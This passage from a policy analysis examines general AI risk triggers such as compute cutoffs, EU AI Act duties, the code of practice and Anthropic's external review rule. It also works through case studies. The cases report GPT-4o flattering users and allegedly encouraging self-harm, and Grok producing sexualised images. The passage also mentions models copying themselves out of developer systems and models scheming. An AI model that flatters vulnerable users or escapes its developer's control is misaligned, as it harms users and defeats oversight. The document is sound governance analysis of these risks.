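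The reply also depends on who else is involved. Suppose a project has six steps that succeed or fail independently, and all six must succeed. A group has a 50% chance of success at five of the steps and a 1% chance at the other, which is laboratory work.

| Situation | Chance that the whole project succeeds |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.03% |
| AI raises one of the 50% steps to 95% | 0.06% |
| The same AI, and a skilled person raises the laboratory step to 90% | 5.3% |

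With the weak link in place, the AI nearly doubles the chance of success, but the chance remains tiny. Once a skilled person removes the weak link, the same AI adds much more, about 2.5 percentage points. So the reply is strongest for a novice or an AI acting alone, and weakest for an expert group that needs help with a single step.

Unreliable advice can be a weak link too. On a factual knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A novice might spend weeks following a wrong guess that an expert might recognise at once.

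Real projects also offer more than one way past an obstacle. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* models biological misuse as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a project into steps and shows how they depend on one another. If several routes lead to the same step, an attacker needs only one, so a model that is weak on most of them may still help. A model's weakness at one step blocks the project only if every route includes that step and no person, tool or other model can make up for it.

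Researchers could test whether this is true of a particular danger by giving teams a harmless project with the same kinds of steps. They would compare how often teams finish it with no AI, with a model that is strong at one step, and with that model plus a specialist for the weakest step. If only the last group finished more often, the weak link would be real but would protect only against unskilled attackers. If the model helped even without the specialist, the reply would fail for that kind of project. There is still little such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that chat interfaces are making biological and chemical tools usable by non-experts, but that few researchers have studied how much easier the tools become to use, and that the effect on overall risk is unclear.

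## What follows when a trigger fires, and which unlisted risks it has caught

A general trigger doesn't identify the danger, so *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a compute cutoff as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". How much protection a general trigger gives depends on what duties follow and whether people can carry them out before they know what the danger is.

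### Duties that make sense without a named danger

Some safeguards require developers to identify the harm first. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing about a danger in finance. Protecting a model against theft doesn't require this, because it keeps thieves from using any of the model's abilities, including those nobody has discovered. But it doesn't help if the danger reaches people through the developer's own product.

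Notification is the least burdensome duty. It does not find dangers by itself, but a regulator that knows a model exists can ask questions about it and compare it with others. Broad testing looks for dangers, but testers can only try what occurs to them. Outside reviewers widen the search because they have different ideas from the developer's staff and less reason to want to find nothing.

Incident reports need the least foresight because they describe harms that have already happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends them on the ground that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. Their drawback is that somebody gets hurt first, which may be tolerable if the harm starts small and grows, but not if it is catastrophic the first time.

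### How a model enters and leaves the European regime

The EU's AI Act applies versions of all these duties to any general-purpose model classified as having "systemic risk". The definition of that risk, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It specifies what might be harmed but not the cause, so it can cover dangers nobody has listed. However, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models.

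A model can acquire the status by presumption, when its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, or by a decision of the European Commission, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 51*. The Commission's text of *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the cutoff or of learning that it will. Suppose a developer plans a 150-day training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a steady pace. The model will pass the cutoff on day 50, but the developer knows this from its plan, so the two weeks can start before the run does. The Commission could then have about five months' notice of the finished model.

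A developer that wants an exemption can make its case in the same notification. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model keeps the status. It is sensible to put the burden of proof for unlisted risks on the developer, but nobody can prove that a model has no unknown dangers. The most practical argument is probably a comparison with more capable models. If several of them have been in wide use for a year without trouble, a weaker model is less likely to have a dangerous ability that they lack. That argument works badly for a model with an unusual strength.

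The criteria for designating a model below the cutoff, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, include how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use. The European Commission says in its FAQ that either can be decisive. The law also presumes a high impact on the market once a developer makes its model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, but must give new reasons.

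These criteria could catch a small model that people have connected to powerful tools, which a count of training operations would miss, but someone still has to notice the model. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models warned that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, had no staff assigned to follow developments at the frontier, and they wanted it to set up a foresight unit. Their statement appears with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers systemic risk.

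Once a model has the status, Article 55 requires its developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with information requests, access to models or recalls until August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

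The cutoff may change, as the European Commission describes it as under review. The chairs had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and they urged the Commission to raise the cutoff, add measures of capability, or let developers contest the presumption more quickly.

### The search beyond four specified risks

The code of practice explains how to look for a risk that nobody has named, which Article 55 does not. The code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it has a recognised way of meeting its legal duties. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other risks.

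The search in the European Commission's chapter has three steps. Staff first list the risks that the model might pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. They must draw on a set of examples ranging from major accidents and public mental health to economic security and concentration of power, and on information about incidents and near misses with similar models. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk, and finally decide which risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

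A model might be exceptionally good at finding loopholes in tax law. No company's risk list covers this, but if thousands of firms used the model at once, a government could lose much of its revenue. Staff who thought of this risk could put it on the first list under economic security. The risk would pass the later steps because only very capable models could find the loopholes, the effect would be large, and the method would spread quickly. The developer would then write scenarios, test the model on real tax codes, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk was acceptable. If it was not, the developer would have to reduce it before going ahead.

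The difficult part is thinking of tax law in the first place. The code helps by requiring developers to gather information that doesn't come from the model, for example through literature reviews, forecasts, expert panels or surveys of people whom the model might affect. It also requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But this testing is part of analysing risks that the developer has already identified, so a company could meet the requirement by exploring freely within cyberattacks and manipulation, without testing the model on tax law. Open-ended testing would be more useful for finding unlisted risks if it came before the first list.

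Risks outside the four specified ones also face a looser standard. For the specified risks, a developer must define measurable risk levels based on capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For any other risk, the developer may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This flexibility is reasonable for dangers that nobody can measure yet, but it also makes it easier for a developer to accept an inconvenient risk.

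After the first assessment, developers run lighter tests at points they choose, which they can define by elapsed time, training compute, wider user access or the computation used for each answer. Tests based on computation per answer could catch a gain in capability that the legal cutoff does not capture. CSET notes that the full process also applies before a significant update to a model already on sale.

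The code also requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is comparable to one already judged safe. The developer can't normally delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This is one of the code's best provisions for unlisted risks, because evaluators can investigate whatever they suspect. But *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff for such work in January 2026. It also reports that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

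Developers must plan their security against attackers including criminal groups, their own employees and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems. The code describes the outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from these security requirements if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for dangers that come with general ability, since a thief could download a more capable model anyway, but it makes less sense when the weaker model has one rare skill.

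The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. They have 15 days for serious harm to a person's physical or mental health, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. Under the European Commission's *Recital 115*, this duty covers incidents that happen despite efforts to identify and prevent risks.

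### Anthropic's rule on outside review

Anthropic also requires outside review when a general trigger fires, but under narrower conditions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires at least one external review when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

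The reviewer sees a version with only the cuts that the law requires. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of its reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions were justified. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Apart from confidential details, they can publish what they like, including concerns about risks that Anthropic did not assess.

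Anthropic says that in April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, gained the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. This could matter more than the automatic rule, because the trust doesn't have to wait for a model to cross any threshold.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, object that the automatic rule applies only in rare circumstances and that Anthropic decides what to redact. The review rule also depends on individual models, so if none crosses the threshold, a literal reading might not require a review even though Anthropic has declared the threshold met for the company as a whole. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports anyway, but review should not depend on goodwill in the situation the rule was written for.

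Crossing the threshold also calls for other measures, several of which don't depend on a particular danger. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. Such a search could find a problem nobody had predicted, though it would be less likely to reveal a harm that develops slowly among the public.

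### Triggers on money, users and rank

*Frontier AI Auditing* compares several possible triggers besides compute and AI research. It concludes that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies than direct measures of capability.

Revenue is the simplest trigger, since large companies already report it. California's SB 53 uses it as a second condition, imposing its fullest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts small firms from those duties, but it would also miss a well-funded start-up, which could train a leading model before selling anything. A trigger based on spending would catch the start-up, at least until better methods made the same model cheap to train. Both triggers have the advantage of covering a whole company, including its security and unreleased models.

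The number of users indicates how many people a model could affect. A small fault in a mediocre chatbot with 500 million users can do a great deal of harm. But a trigger based on the number of users would miss a much stronger model that only the developer's staff can use.

The auditing paper's definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Including systems improves on most rules, because a model with good tools can count as more capable than the same model alone. Because the threshold is relative, it moves automatically as the best models and systems improve, and it needs no estimate of training compute.

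The range of scores in scope depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the best model scores 160 on a capability index. If the top score rose 15 points in the past year, every model at 145 or above is in scope. If progress slows to three points a year, only models at 157 or above remain, and a developer could fall out of scope without its model becoming any safer. If the pace rises to 30 points a year, every model at 130 or above is in scope. Covering more models during rapid progress may suit a catch-all trigger, since there is less time to learn about each one, but auditors would have the most work when they were already busiest.

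| Trigger | Dangerous model it could miss | Harmless model it could flag |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A start-up's first leading model | A weak model from a rich company |
| Spending | A strong model trained cheaply | An expensive failure |
| Users | A strong model used only inside its developer | A popular but limited chatbot |
| Within a year of the best | A specialised model with low general scores | A capable model with good safeguards |

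The paper acknowledges that its definition would miss specialised systems, and suggests using several thresholds, any one of which could act as the trigger. METR's template for smaller developers combines its conditions in the same way. SB 53 instead applies its fullest duties only when a developer has both a large training run and high revenue, which means fewer false alarms but more misses. Regulators could reduce the burden of the broader approach by quickly exempting models that plainly pose little risk, but many lack the technical staff to do this.

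### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best test of a catch-all trigger is a harm that the lists missed. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that it praised bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training that had limited flattery.

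In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him, and other families brought similar cases. In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress, and the lawsuits concern months of use, not only the few days when the withdrawn update was live.

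Like scheming, flattery was a known problem missing from OpenAI's risk list. Ten days before the update, the company had published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked three categories of risk and no longer tracked persuasion. OpenAI had already instructed its models, in published guidelines, to avoid flattery, and Ren and colleagues had measured it in 2024.

By outside estimates, GPT-4o had probably passed the European cutoff but not the American one. No duty followed, because Article 55 did not yet apply. Even if it had, the cutoff would not have flagged the April update, which changed the model's manner but left its general capability about the same. Compute, benchmark scores and time horizon would all have been nearly identical before and after.

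The European process could still have helped, since the developer of a model above the cutoff must assess it again before a significant update. The code includes public mental health among its examples of risks and requires developers to consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. The flattery would not have been hard to find, since some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, the other tests looked good, and a small trial showed that users liked the update. A duty to investigate warnings like the testers' might have stopped it.

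Rare harm to vulnerable users is much harder to find in advance. If a model seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including one such case, and it would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance. Among 800 million users, the same rate would harm 80,000. Incident reports are a more realistic way to detect this kind of harm, if doctors, families and users can report it and someone looks for a pattern.

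A developer might also have argued that the law didn't cover the risk. Small models can flatter people too, so the harm is not obviously specific to the most advanced capabilities. The chairs wanted to limit the rules to frontier risks, which would strengthen that argument. *Frontier AI Auditing*, written after the reports of harm, avoids this problem by making emergent social effects one of its four audit categories, with addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm as examples.

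### Sexualised images

From late December 2025, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of women and children to make them appear undressed or sexualised. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Specialised "nudification" apps had offered similar edits for years.

Whether this risk was unlisted depends on the list. Most company policies leave it out, though Cohere's includes child sexual exploitation. The European Commission's chapter, which xAI had signed in the summer of 2025, lists child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent among the examples that developers must consider when they search for other risks.

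The general cutoffs give a confusing answer. Outside estimates put the language models behind Grok above 10²⁶ operations, but an attached image generator made the pictures, and xAI has not published its training compute. Many nudification tools need far less. Stability AI reported that an early version of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download and adapt, took 150,000 hours on A100 chips. Even at full speed, that is

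150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations

or about a sixtieth of the European cutoff. A rule that covered only models above the cutoff would have left such tools alone.

Broad testing of Grok would have revealed the problem in minutes, since a tester had only to upload a photograph and ask. But people already knew that image generators could do this, and xAI's failure was releasing the feature without adequate safeguards. It is also unclear whether the code's process would have forced xAI to act. Small models can make the same images, so xAI could have dropped the risk when checking whether it was specific to high-impact capabilities, even though it is among the examples.

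The EU responded by adding to its list. Its ban on nudification apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban doesn't depend on training compute, so it applies to the small tools as well as Grok. A direct rule works better than any general measure for a harm that people already understand.

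### Hurried repairs to software

The third case is about defenders having to keep up with AI. In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, rushed out fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Word leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

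Outages followed in November at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), along with a network fault that grounded flights across the country. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the Associated Press reported no evidence that the outages were connected or came from a cyberattack. But organisations were racing to repair flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such repairs. With one outage officially linked to the repairs, the evidence for a wider pattern is thin.

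As a hypothetical example, if one repair in 200 causes an outage, an organisation that makes 20 repairs a month should expect an outage every ten months. If AI finds so many flaws that the organisation has to make 400 repairs a month, it should expect two outages a month. Haste would also make each repair riskier.

Almost every risk list includes cyberattacks, but the entries are about attackers. Here people used the same cyber ability for defence, and the response caused the disruption, which is a path to harm that the lists didn't include. The models that researchers used had probably passed a general cutoff, although public reports don't identify every model that found a flaw.

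The lists had already led evaluators to the ability, as with OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, though a general trigger could have done so too. Foreseeing that the ability could cause a wave of outages takes someone who understands how organisations repair software. The European process could involve such a person, because it requires developers to write risk scenarios and allows them to consult experts. Its examples also include risks to critical infrastructure. The expert would ask what happens if every large organisation learns of hundreds of flaws in the same month.

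Incident reporting would work less well here than in the case of GPT-4o. An outage that ends the same afternoon is not irreversible, so the two-day deadline might never apply. The organisation that installed the repair may not know that AI found the flaw, and the developer may not know that its model was involved. The duties also apply to one model at a time, even though the harm comes from many models and many users at once.

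### What drove the harm in each case

One way to sort these cases is to ask which single change would have prevented the harm. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update removed its extra flattery without making the model less capable, so that harm came from design. The scale of the harm came from reach, since the same fault in a model with a thousand users would have hurt few people. The harm from the images also came from design, because xAI chose to offer an editing feature with weak safeguards, and from reach, because users could publish the results on a social network with one click.

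Only the disruption from repairs depended on a recent rise in capability, because earlier models could not find serious flaws fast enough to overwhelm the people repairing them. The damage also depended on how many organisations had to respond at once and how well they had prepared.

A catch-all capability trigger does little against the first two harms except bring companies under broader duties. That can still be useful, because the companies with the largest models tend to have the most users. But a trigger based on the number of users would select widely used products more directly, and it would also cover a popular companion app built on a small model.

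In these three cases, no general measure led anyone to discover an unlisted danger before it hurt people. However, the European duties came too late for GPT-4o, and the Commission could not yet enforce them when Grok produced its images. For most of the period, the cutoff had few duties or enforcement powers attached to it.

Three cases are also weak evidence of how often such triggers would work. If a trigger had failed in all three after a fair trial, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level, because a trigger that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. That calculation assumes a random sample of unlisted harms, but all three cases became news, which favours harms that are visible and already under way. A danger that broad testing found early would probably lead to a quiet repair or a new entry on a risk list, and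 people would later remember it as a listed risk. Nor can we estimate the rate of false alarms from these cases, since that would require a count of the models that passed a cutoff, went through all the resulting duties and turned out to be harmless.
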